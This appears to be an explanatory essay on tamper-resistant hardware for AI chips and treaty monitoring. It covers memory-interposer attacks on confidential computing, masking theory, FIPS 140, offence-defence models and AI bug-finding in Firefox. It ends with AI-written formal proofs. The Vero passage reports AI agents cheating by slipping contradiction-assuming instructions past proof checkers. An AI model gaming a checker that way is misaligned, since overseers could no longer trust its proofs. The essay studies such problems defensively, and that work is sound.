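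The makers' reply is partly fair. Both had stated the limit in advance, and a guarded data centre does make it harder to install such a board. But Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use the technology because they do not want to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks, for instance, admit any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is. The makers' assumption about who would have the machine was wrong for these customers, and it would be just as wrong for an arms control agreement.

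In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al.) described a more powerful attack, which uses a board built from $159 of parts to drop selected writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot tell that it is out of date. On Intel's system, the researchers read the memory of another customer's protected machine and made a machine of their own pass attestation as if it were running trusted software. Intel's stronger optional mode prevents the memory read but not the false attestation.

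The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the newer memory standard had blocked the technique behind Battering RAM, so the team found a different one. The $159 figure excludes the cost of the research, which involved nine people from universities and Google. It is closer to what the next attacker would pay, since the team has published its designs.

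Some recent attacks need no physical access, so a maker cannot dismiss them by declaring physical attacks out of scope. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor. The attack combined a flaw in how the chip decrypts its internal software with poor access control on the fuses that hold the secret.

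Some customers have responded to TEE.fail by checking where a machine is, or by accepting only specific processors they know are in secure buildings. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is also building in protection for the back of the chip. Anderson and Kuhn described attacking a chip from the back thirty years earlier, when Sandia National Laboratories had recently declassified a method of looking through the back of a chip with an infrared laser.

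### What theory allows

In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no general method can scramble programs so thoroughly that a person with the code learns only what they could by submitting inputs and looking at the outputs. A designer therefore can't rely on such a method to make a protective casing unnecessary.

The proof uses a program that no scrambling can protect. In simplified form, the program contains two long random passwords, *a* and *b*, and a secret. If someone enters *a*, it answers *b*. It also accepts other programs as input, runs each of them on *a*, and prints the secret if the result is *b*. A person who can only submit inputs has no realistic chance of getting the secret, because they would have to guess one of the passwords. But a person who has the code, however scrambled, can give the program its own code as input. That copy answers *a* with *b*, so the program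 prints the secret.

Barak and colleagues proved the theorem using programs they had designed to be impossible to hide, so it may still be possible to hide other programs. Cryptographers have since found ways to do a weaker kind of scrambling, but these are far too slow for ordinary use. The theorem does rule out a tool that would make any software safe to hand to an opponent, so a designer who wants to protect every program also needs some physical barrier.

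The barrier need not keep the attacker out completely. Anderson and Kuhn describe a nuclear control device, carried on airborne command posts, that was supposed to destroy itself with explosives. In tests, chip fragments one millimetre across survived the blast, so programmers split each key into two components and stored them more than a millimetre apart to keep any such fragment from holding both.

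Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner turned this idea into a theory of circuits in 2003. They assumed an attacker can read any *t* wires of a chip at a time but no more. To store one secret bit as three shares, the chip picks the first two shares at random and sets the third so that the number of 1s is odd if the secret is 1 and even if it is 0.

| Secret bit | Possible shares, all equally likely |
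|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Suppose the attacker has needles on the first two shares and reads 0 and 1. The secret is 0 if the third share is 1, and it is 1 if the third share is 0. Both cases are equally likely, and the same holds for any two shares and any values the attacker reads. More computing power would not help the attacker, as with the one-time pad.

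The chip also has to calculate with the secret bits without putting their shares back together. To flip a secret bit, it flips one share. To find whether two secret bits differ (an XOR), it compares them share by share. AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, is harder. The chip multiplies each of the three shares of one bit by each of the three shares of the other, which makes nine products, and mixes in three fresh random bits so that the intermediate results reveal nothing about the secret bits. This takes nine AND gates and twelve XOR gates in place of a single AND gate.

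Some wires in this calculation depend on more than one share, so the original proof requires 2*t* + 1 shares to resist *t* probes. Three shares guarantee safety against only one probe during a calculation, although they withstand two while the bit is in storage. With *m* shares, an AND takes *m*² + 2*m*(*m* − 1) gates, so the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of probes. Anderson and Kuhn mention laboratories that had sets of nine probes. To resist nine, a designer would need 19 shares per bit and 1,045 gates for every original AND gate.

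That is a large overhead, but it might be acceptable in a small circuit that only handles keys. The bigger uncertainty is whether real attackers stay within the limit. An instrument that images a whole region of the chip reads far more than nine wires, and neighbouring wires can influence each other, so one needle can pick up two shares. The guarantee also covers only attackers who read values. Attacks that alter values, as DDRop does in memory, require a different defence, and a later extension of the theory covers limited tampering of this kind.

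### The highest certificate and the state attacker

Buyers who cannot test a device themselves usually rely on FIPS 140, the US government standard for equipment that holds keys. The lowest of its four levels, level 1, requires little physical protection beyond ordinary production quality. Level 2 adds seals or other means of showing tampering, and level 3 adds a strong enclosure that erases the keys when someone opens a cover. At level 4, the device must detect penetration from any direction, erase its keys at once, and stay secure at abnormal voltages and temperatures. The 4758 was the first device to reach level 4, but its certificate covered only the card and its basic software, not the banking program that Clayton and Bond attacked.

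Few products have followed it. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. This is partly because most buyers will not pay for so much protection. Anderson and Kuhn quote a smartcard company's marketing director as saying there was no demand for anything really sophisticated. They judged that even major banks would refuse the cost and inconvenience of nuclear-grade protection.

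There are also engineering obstacles. The sensors need a battery to keep working when someone cuts the power, and the owner can lose the device to a false alarm. Heat is a particular problem for AI chips. Each can give off up to 1,200 watts, and all of that heat has to pass through or around the barrier that keeps tools out. For air-cooled chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through without leaving a straight path for a probe.

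Nobody has publicly broken any of the four devices. Petrie and Aarne are unsure how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. The makers publish little about how the protection works, which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle.

A state can spend far more on an attack than any of the researchers in this history did. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories, plans for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and knowledge years ahead of anything public. It notes that the makers of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

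*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, observes that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed with state attackers in mind. The agenda calls for a "secure weight module", a sealed device that would store an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model inside. To build one, engineers would first need a specification for tamper resistance that goes beyond FIPS 140-3, including stronger defences against physical, electromagnetic and power-analysis attacks. They would also need a powerful AI chip that can only run models, whereas the chips in existing security modules are relatively simple.

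The third missing piece is an interface that does not leak the weights through the model's answers. Decades of research have established which commands are safe for a module that holds cryptographic keys, but Gekker and colleagues find no equivalent for AI models. The history of the 4758 suggests that a safe interface matters as much as the casing.

A handbook published in 2023 estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against states. The short end of that range has already passed. The handbook describes the problem as an area of active research and puts the complete module several more years away.

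### How far the record supports a forecast

There is no public report of anyone defeating the casing of a current level 4 device. The argument that people will break the next protection because they have broken every one so far therefore starts from too strong a premise. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the casings are secure, because a state that had opened one would keep quiet about it and few academics can afford to ruin expensive hardware for practice.

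The conclusion is also too broad for the sample. Most of the broken devices were cheap or had to be fast, and the makers of the server processors had said that they did not defend against physical attack. Several weaknesses came from design compromises that a maker with other priorities could have avoided. Intel, for example, had already sold a processor whose encryption changed with every write. This record is a good reason to expect that an owner with basic electronics tools will be able to break the next mass-market processor, but it is poor evidence about the best device anyone could build.

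Still, the record should worry anyone designing such a device. Experts had singled out both the Dallas chip and the 4758 for their security, and in each case the attacker ignored the physical protection and exploited the device's normal operation. Estimates of attack costs have also been unreliable. The $170,000 estimate for intercepting memory traffic was more than 170 times too high, and a designer who relied on it would have thought hobbyists were no threat. The attackers were mostly students and academics, so a state could do at least as much.

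The better evidence about states is the agency official's assessment and the behaviour of the people who guard nuclear weapons. Both suggest that in 1996 governments did not expect secrets stored in a chip to stay safe indefinitely once a rival had the chip. However, the official was anonymous and was assessing the technology of the time. A defender may also only need to make an attack expensive and slow, for example if inspectors return before an attacker can finish.

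The attacks exploited predictable encryption, missing checks and unsafe combinations of commands, all of which a more careful designer could have avoided. None depended on a law of physics that made defence impossible. But a more careful designer would still face physical constraints, such as having to let heat out of the enclosure and decide how readily an alarm should destroy a working chip.

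## Does the attacker always have the advantage?

Even a careful designer makes some mistakes and has to find them before an attacker does. An old argument holds that designers will fail at this, because they must close every hole while the attacker needs only one. Suppose a system could fail in 100 places and its designer has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting all 100 right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 1,000 places it drops below 0.01%. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, an October 2025 essay by Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron on Schneier on Security, says the balance has long been skewed towards attackers and warns that AI could tip it completely.

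The argument is weaker when an attacker needs more than one hole. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker who takes over that process usually needs another flaw to get out of it. If a system has three layers and the attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1%. But this holds only if the attacker has to face every layer and the layers fail independently. The metal layer on the Dallas chip didn't make Kuhn's attack harder, because he never had to deal with it.

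### A lone attacker against an army of testers

Anderson gave a numerical example of the contest between attacker and defender in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He imagined a product about as complex as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of 1,000,000,000 hours of testing to find. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and control of the commercial evaluation laboratories, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

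Each bug has a one in a billion chance of turning up in any hour of testing. With a million bugs, a tester finds one about every 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson wrote that Brian finds 100,000 in the same year and therefore has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Both figures are ten times too high, because at one bug per 1,000 hours, Brian's 10,000,000 hours of testing yield 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total.

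The correction strengthens Anderson's argument. He expected Brian to find Paddy's first bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. On the corrected figures, Brian has less than a 10% chance of having found any given one of Paddy's ten bugs after ten years, and he needs to have found them all. Anderson concluded that an attacker with quite modest resources can break anything "at all large and complex", as long as it has enough flaws for different testers to find different ones.

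Brian's total also assumes that everyone who finds a flaw tells him, which Anderson doubted. He described the head of an American intelligence agency whose staff discover a new way to attack Windows. Reporting it to Microsoft would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping quiet would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for its own successful operations, while its superiors will probably never hear about the foreign attacks it failed to prevent. So some of a country's most skilled testing may do nothing for its defence.

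### How much testing would be enough

A formula gives the amount of testing Brian would need. Let M be a flaw's mean discovery time in hours, and let T be the hours of testing so far. The chance of finding the flaw in any one hour is 1/M, so the chance of missing it is 1 − 1/M. If each hour is an independent try, the chance of missing it T times in a row is (1 − 1/M)^T. For large M this is almost exactly e^(−T/M), where e is about 2.718. The chance that testers have found the flaw is therefore 1 − e^(−T/M).

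For Anderson's product, with M = 10⁹ hours, the formula gives these results:

| Hours of testing (T) | Chance of having found a given flaw | Flaws left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ (one year of Brian's testing) | 1% | 990,000 |
| 10⁸ | 9.5% | 905,000 |
| 10⁹ | 63% | 368,000 |
| 4.6 × 10⁹ | 99% | 10,000 |

Testing for the full mean discovery time finds only 63% of the flaws, because some turn up early and others take far longer than average. But if Brian could test for 4.6 billion hours and repair everything he found, only 10,000 flaws would remain, and Paddy, working 1,000 hours a year, would need about a century to find one of them.

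People could not do this much testing. At 2,000 working hours a year, 4.6 billion hours would take 2.3 million testers a full year. About 525,000 machines running day and night could do it in the same time if each were as good as one of Brian's testers, and fewer would be needed if they worked faster than people. Machine testing on this scale could therefore reverse Anderson's conclusion without any change to his model.

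The reversal happens only if the number of flaws is finite and programmers don't add new ones as fast as testers remove old ones. Repairs also have to reach users quickly, because Paddy can still exploit a flaw Brian has found until users have the fix. Finally, the formula assumes every flaw takes the same average time to find, but real flaws vary enormously. Testers find the easy ones first, so most of the remaining flaws are hard to find, and progress slows more than the table suggests.

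Anderson considered several ways to overcome the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers to keep up his rate, which is still far less than Brian needs. One repair might remove many flaws at once, as when a new compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) blocks a common type of memory error. A proof that rules out a whole class of flaw would have a similar effect. The makers could also keep the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon in commercial software, because it would make work harder for the application developers whom operating system makers need to attract.

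### When both sides test more

Attackers can buy machines too. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when attacker and defender both increase their efforts. In their model of software flaws, the two sides search independently and nobody adds new flaws during the search. The attacker gains a zero-day whenever they find a usable flaw that the defender has missed.

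If a system has ten flaws and the attacker and defender each find one, the defender has probably missed the attacker's, and the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found). If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, because the defender will on average have missed half of the attacker's five. The expected number falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and to zero when each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They compare the defender to a country building a border wall, where a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice as much as a wall along half of it.

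The same thing happens in Anderson's example if Paddy can match Brian hour for hour. With 10 million hours each, Paddy can expect about 10,000 zero-days. The number peaks at 250,000 when each side has tested for about 690 million hours, falls back to about 10,000 at 4.6 billion hours each, and reaches one at 13.8 billion hours each. Better tools for everyone could therefore multiply the number of zero-days by 25 before reducing it, and removing the last few flaws takes a disproportionate share of the work.

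Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the pattern survived when they relaxed their assumptions. The defender benefits if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which might happen if both use similar automated tools. They judged the short-term effect of automation to be ambiguous, but expected it to favour defence decisively in the long run, provided defenders could find a large majority of their flaws faster than programmers introduced new ones.

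Both calculations treat an hour of testing as a unit that anyone can buy. Slayton (2017) argued in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that the balance between offence and defence makes sense only for a specific operation between specific opponents, because it depends on how skilled the organisations are and how complicated their goals are. She defined the balance as the benefit of an attack minus its cost, relative to the benefit of defence minus its cost. She attributed most successful attacks to poor management by defenders and to attackers having simpler goals.

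Slayton's main example was Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. She estimated that it probably cost its American and Israeli makers much more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months. Breaking into the computers was the cheaper part. The attackers also had to know how the centrifuges behaved under pressure, and engineers pass on much of that knowledge in person rather than in writing. But she added that both sides valued the outcome at far more than they spent, so a high cost does not necessarily deter a state.

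The difficulty of attacking a chip-monitoring device would depend heavily on the attacker's goal. An owner who only wants to stop the device from reporting can smash it. An owner who wants it to keep sending false but believable reports has to understand both the device and the inspectors' other sources of information, and keep up the deception for years. Slayton's cost estimates are dated, though, because skilled labour dominated the cost of Stuxnet for both sides and AI can now do some of that work.

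### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has published the most detailed account of cheap testing on a large program. In February 2026 its engineers began working with Anthropic to search the browser for flaws. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the first search, with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports. Of these, 22 were security flaws, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 148. In April, Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that engineers had found with Claude Mythos Preview.

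The comparison overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla had also improved its methods. Its engineers built a system that points a model at one part of the code, tells it there is a bug there, and asks for a test that triggers the bug. The system can throw out any report it cannot reproduce. Earlier attempts had produced too many false alarms to be practical.

Some of the flaws were 15 or 20 years old. One could be triggered by just a web page with a table of more than 65,535 rows, the largest number that fits in 16 bits. Automated tools that feed programs random inputs had missed it for years.

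Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Its engineers usually do not check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw. They assume one could if the flaw causes certain kinds of memory error. Most real attacks would have to combine several flaws, so a single flaw is usually not enough to take over a computer.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues from these results that attackers could lose their advantage. They had it because machines missed flaws that people could find, and a determined attacker could spend months of expert labour on finding just one. If machines can find everything that people can, finding any flaw takes little labour. Mozilla had seen no flaw in the results that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expects this to continue because people designed Firefox in modules that they could reason about, and it concludes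 that "the defects are finite". In a footnote, Mozilla concedes that AI-written code could outgrow human understanding, in which case flaws might become more complex at least as fast as the tools improve.

The number of defects is almost certainly finite, but that does not show how many are left. A search by one model also cannot reveal defects that the model is unable to detect. If Mozilla is right that defenders can find them all, the number of new discoveries should eventually fall.

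The figures for the autumn come from news reports on each release. 窓の杜's *「Firefox 158」が正式公開* (2026), from a Japanese software news site, gives 77 fixes for the release of 13 October. For the next one, two weeks later, Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, gives 167. The Japanese site's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) and *Mozilla、「Firefox 161」を正式リリース* (2026) give 99 and 110 for the two November releases. Combined with Mozilla's own monthly figures for the period up to April, they show a sharp rise and a partial fall:

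| Period | Security flaws fixed in Firefox |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026, each | 60–70 |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| October 2026 (Firefox 158 and 159) | 244 |
| November 2026 (Firefox 160 and 161) | 209 |

The autumn figures leave out any smaller updates between the main releases, so the true decline may be less steep. Mozilla has also changed how it lists bugs. The notice for Firefox 150 had only 41 entries, because three of them bundled 316 bugs that Mozilla had found itself. According to Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), every such bug now gets its own entry. The number of entries therefore rose fourfold, from 41 in April to 167 in late October, although the number of bugs roughly halved.

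Discoveries have therefore fallen since April, but they are still at least seven times as frequent as in 2025, and the last four releases show no steady decline. The flaws have not become less serious either. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159 as high severity, or 65%, which is almost the same share as among the 271 in April.

Others also keep finding flaws that Mozilla's searches missed. In November OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Anderson's point that different testers find different bugs could explain this, but so could a stronger model or newly written code.

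Two independent searches of the same version would give a better estimate of how many flaws remain. If each found 100 flaws and 50 were the same, each would have caught half of the flaws the other found, which suggests a total of around 200. Mozilla repairs flaws as it finds them, so searching a later version would not reveal the overlap. The second search would have to use the old version.

One result favours the defenders more clearly than the counts do. Human researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox by altering certain shared templates in the browser's privileged code. Mozilla's engineers changed the design so that nobody could alter the templates by default, rather than fixing each case separately. When they later read the logs of the AI searches, they saw that the models had tried this route many times and failed. Such a design change is the second of Anderson's ways out,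 and it does not depend on finding every flaw.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

When Mozilla announced its results, Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. This was more hopeful than his essay six months earlier, but Mozilla meets the condition better than most. More than 100 people contributed code to its effort, and browsers usually update themselves. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) describes a new two-week release cycle.

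Other software makers face the same repair work. Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos through a programme called Glasswing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic used the model to find thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser, and is disclosing them to the makers. Mozilla found that every flaw still needed careful attention to repair properly, so a project that can't spare 100 contributors could take far longer.

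Microsoft's lists of repairs are longer still. Its monthly update in November fixed more than 1,000 flaws for the second month in a row, according to the Japanese site 窓の杜. Of the November flaws, 64 were critical, and attackers were known to have exploited only one, in the email program Outlook.

Many of these flaws may have been there for years, so a high count does not show that software is getting worse. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts are an unreliable measure of security, because companies do not have to record the flaws they find in their own products. The count of exploited flaws is better evidence of harm, although it also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed.

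Updates can help attackers. An attacker can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, then exploit that flaw on machines that have not been updated. This used to require an expert. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla has seen signs that an AI model called GLM 5.3 can do it for Firefox. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux's core and written 948 working exploits that give an attacker greater control of the machine. Users therefore have less time to install an update before attackers can exploit the flaw it fixes, and some machines never get updates.

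### A device that nobody can patch

A sealed device meets two of the conditions for the defender's success unusually well. It has a finite number of flaws, and nobody adds new ones after the maker closes the case. But nobody can repair it after that either, so the maker has to find every flaw that matters before delivery. Updates would allow later repairs, but they would also give attackers another target, and a rival state would have to trust whoever signed them.

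The maker's testing ends when the device is delivered, but the owner can keep searching for flaws with every better tool that appears during the device's life. If Mozilla had stopped updating Firefox in February, after fixing the 22 flaws from the first search, the browser would probably still have contained most of the 271 that Mozilla fixed in April. The owner can also examine the device in a laboratory. Slayton counted defenders' complete access to their own systems as an advantage over attackers, who see only part of them, but an attacker who holds the device no longer has that handicap.

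A monitoring device can be much simpler than a browser, which helps its maker. The maker has no application developers to please, so Anderson's commercial objection to small systems does not apply. Suppose the device's program is a thousandth the size of his imaginary product, with 1,000 flaws instead of a million. The same testing covers much less code, so suppose also that each flaw turns up a thousand times sooner, after 1,000,000 hours on average. Brian's 10,000,000 hours are then ten times the mean discovery time. The expected number of flaws left is 1,000 × e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.05, so there is a roughly 96% chance that none remain.

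In this example, the attacker's skill would matter much less than how much testing the maker had done before delivery. With one million hours of testing instead of ten million, about 370 flaws would remain. A state with 1,000 experts, the size of operation that the draft SL5 standard is meant to address, could expect to find one of them within three hours. After ten million hours, there would probably be no flaws left for the same team to find, but if one had survived, the team would have about an 86% chance of finding it within a year.

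These figures hold only if testers recognise a flaw when they meet it. Checking the program on the IBM 4758 against its specification for a billion hours would not have exposed the attack Clayton and Bond found, because the program was doing what its designers intended. The makers of the Dallas chip had apparently never considered the kind of attack Kuhn used. The mean time to discover such a flaw is effectively infinite until somebody thinks to look for it, and an attacker may do so first.

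A machine can run a program billions of times, but each attempt to drill into a casing takes laboratory time and may destroy a sample. The attacker faces the same limits, so for the casing the balance between attack and defence depends more on budgets and skilled staff, as Slayton argued, than on computing time.

Inspectors who cannot repair a device can still replace it. If they swap each device every year for a newly tested version, the owner has a year instead of a decade to find and exploit a surviving flaw. The makers can also search the old version for flaws with the latest tools and remove any they find from the next version.

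## Can a proof rule out every attack?

Testing finds flaws one at a time, and testers recognise only the kinds of flaw they know to look for. A proof can rule out all the flaws it covers at once, including ones nobody has thought of. In formal verification, a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program or design meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do.

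### A proof about a PIN

Suppose a bank card should stop a thief from trying all 10,000 four-digit PINs. The specification is that the card never checks more than three wrong PINs in a row. The card's program stores a number *n*, the tries left, which starts at 3. Each time someone enters a PIN, the program follows these steps:

1. If *n* is 0, refuse the entry.
2. Otherwise, compare the entry with the stored PIN.
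3. If they match, open and set *n* back to 3.
4. If they differ, subtract 1 from *n*.

A tester can try only some of the infinitely many sequences of entries. The proof covers all of them by tracking one more number, *w*, which counts the wrong PINs the card has checked since the last correct one. At the start *w* is 0 and *n* is 3, so *w* + *n* = 3. No entry changes that sum:

| What happens | *w* | *n* | *w* + *n* |
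|---|---|---|---|
| The card refuses the entry | unchanged | unchanged | 3 |
| The PIN is right | becomes 0 | becomes 3 | 3 |
| The PIN is wrong | rises by 1 | falls by 1 | 3 |

The program subtracts from *n* only when *n* is above 0, so *n* never becomes negative. Since *w* = 3 − *n*, *w* can never exceed 3, as the specification requires. Mathematicians call a statement that stays true at every step, such as *w* + *n* = 3, an invariant.

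Somebody has to think of the invariant, but checking the proof takes only arithmetic. A proof checker, which is a program that confirms that each line of a proof follows from earlier lines under fixed rules, can be very small. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) cites a 300-line checker for MetaMath, a system that can express all of mainstream mathematics. Anyone who trusts the checker and the specification can accept a proof without trusting the person or AI that found it.

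The specification needs as much care as the program. A card that refuses every PIN, including the right one, never checks a wrong PIN, so it meets the specification. The designer has to exclude such a card by adding a requirement that the right PIN opens the card whenever *n* is above 0.

### seL4 and an unmanned helicopter

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each of them may touch. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia published a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C meet their specification. Ordinary testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the work on the proof exposed another 144. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took some 20 person-years, including the time spent on building tools. It took for granted that the compiler, a few hundred lines of assembly code and the processor worked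 correctly, although later work covered the compiler's output too.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried the method on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. When the programme began, a red team (hackers who attack a system on its owner's behalf) could take over the aircraft fairly easily. Engineers then replaced key parts of the software with verified code and used seL4 to separate them from the rest. In the summer of 2015 the red team had six weeks to try again. It started with access to one part of the onboard computer system, which a real attacker would have had to break into first, but found no way from there to the flight controls.

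An exercise like this is useful even when there is a proof, because hackers can attack in ways that the proof assumes won't happen. For example, the red team could have exploited any weakness that the compiler had introduced. But the team had only six weeks, while a state could keep a captured device for years, and the team attacked software rather than cutting open chips.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on protecting AI chips, the computer scientist David Dalrymple, known as davidad, argues from HACMS that if attacker and defender are both as capable as possible, then in software "the defender just wins". The reason resembles the argument for the one-time pad, since a proof that covers every possible input holds no matter how clever the person choosing the input is. The proof excludes every bug that would violate the specification, so Anderson's Brian would not have to find those bugs one by one before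 Paddy did.

Davidad makes exceptions for supply-chain, electromagnetic and physical attacks. He also thinks a lot of work remains, such as verifying the drivers that would let seL4 run Nvidia's chips. Within software, his conclusion is right only about flaws that the specification rules out. The original seL4 proof, for instance, did not cover secrets that leak through a program's timing.

### How well AI writes verified code

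Few organisations can devote 20 person-years to proving 8,700 lines correct, so davidad's conclusion had little practical importance while people had to write the proofs. In November 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark reported in *Provably Safe AI* that AI's success rates at writing proofs were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages with proof tools.

The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), in which Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine AI models a specification, asked each for a program and a proof, and counted a task as solved if any model succeeded. The best single model solved about 68% of tasks in Dafny, 31% in Rust and 18% in Lean. Most tasks called for a single function, and programmers could typically solve them in under 100 lines.

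The Lean figure was soon out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a new test on 423 of the Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 did little better than GPT-5 when it had to answer without reasoning first. It improved enormously once it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search a library of known theorems:

| Model and method | Lean tasks solved |
|---|---|
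| GPT-5 in the original test | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with nearly the same method, no reasoning | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, memory and search, up to 10 calls per task | 60.3% |
| The same with up to 50 calls | 95.0% |

The ten-call run cost about $65 at list prices for all 423 tasks. Most of the 2025 shortfall therefore came from how the researchers used the models, and Tegmark's 27% understated what AI could do with better tools.

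Other results from 2026 suggest the same. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, let Claude Opus 4.7 choose its own approach in the proof system Coq. It proved every statement they gave it, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI provers had managed barely one in eight. In October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported that several combinations of model and tools reached the maximum score on 100 proof tasks from real Lean projects. The researchers did not try the full set of 500.

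Scores still depend heavily on the tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, February 2026) tested models on 77 classical algorithms with identical specifications in three languages. Gemini-3 Flash solved only 40.3% in Dafny, usually the easiest of the three. A whole program is also harder to verify than its parts, because changing one function can invalidate proofs elsewhere.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) tested this with 43 projects adapted from real software. Each AI agent was given the specifications and had 90 minutes to write all the code and proofs. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, finished 27 projects and proved 87% of the individual specifications. The specifications it missed tended to depend on a few shared invariants that it never found. Ten projects were not finished by any agent. More time might have helped the slower agents, which were still writing proofs when time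 ran out, and developers have since released stronger models.

The agents also tried to cheat. One trick that Bursuc and colleagues had to block was an instruction that makes the checker assume a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. In *Vero*, for 14% of the specifications that the best agent left unfinished, the graders had rejected its proofs as cheating. An untrusted AI can safely write proofs, but only if the checker rejects any assumptions the AI has slipped in.

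Better provers do not fix bad specifications. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This check cannot catch a specification that is possible to meet but wrong, like the one that allowed a card to refuse every PIN.

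### Proofs about physical devices

Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to extend proof from programs to machines. They propose "provably compliant hardware", which would run a program only if the program came with a proof that it obeyed agreed rules. A graphics chip might check for a proof before running an AI system, and a DNA synthesiser might do the same before making a sequence. Someone who wanted to break the rules would then attack the checking hardware, so the proposal depends on tamper protection.

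Each device would carry sensors for things like temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields, and would erase its keys when it sensed an intrusion. The IBM 4758 already did some of this in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro also want "proofs of detection of every physically possible attack", which is a much higher standard of evidence. The designer would have to show, from the laws of physics, that nobody can reach the keys without first setting off a sensor.

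They accept that an opponent with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that automatic erasure gives attackers a way to disable one. The proof would therefore protect the secrets and the rules, while a network of other devices would have to compensate for the loss of a device.

They also argue that safety requires a proof. Citing a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, they reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. For a machine with finitely many states, the link between proof and violation is easy to see without Gödel's theorem, because someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and the list would either contain a violation or prove there is none.

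In practice, a memory of only 300 bits has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A system can therefore be safe even though nobody can prove it by listing every state, and a shorter proof may be hard to find. The argument also applies only to a mathematical description of the machine, and an attacker can use anything the description leaves out.

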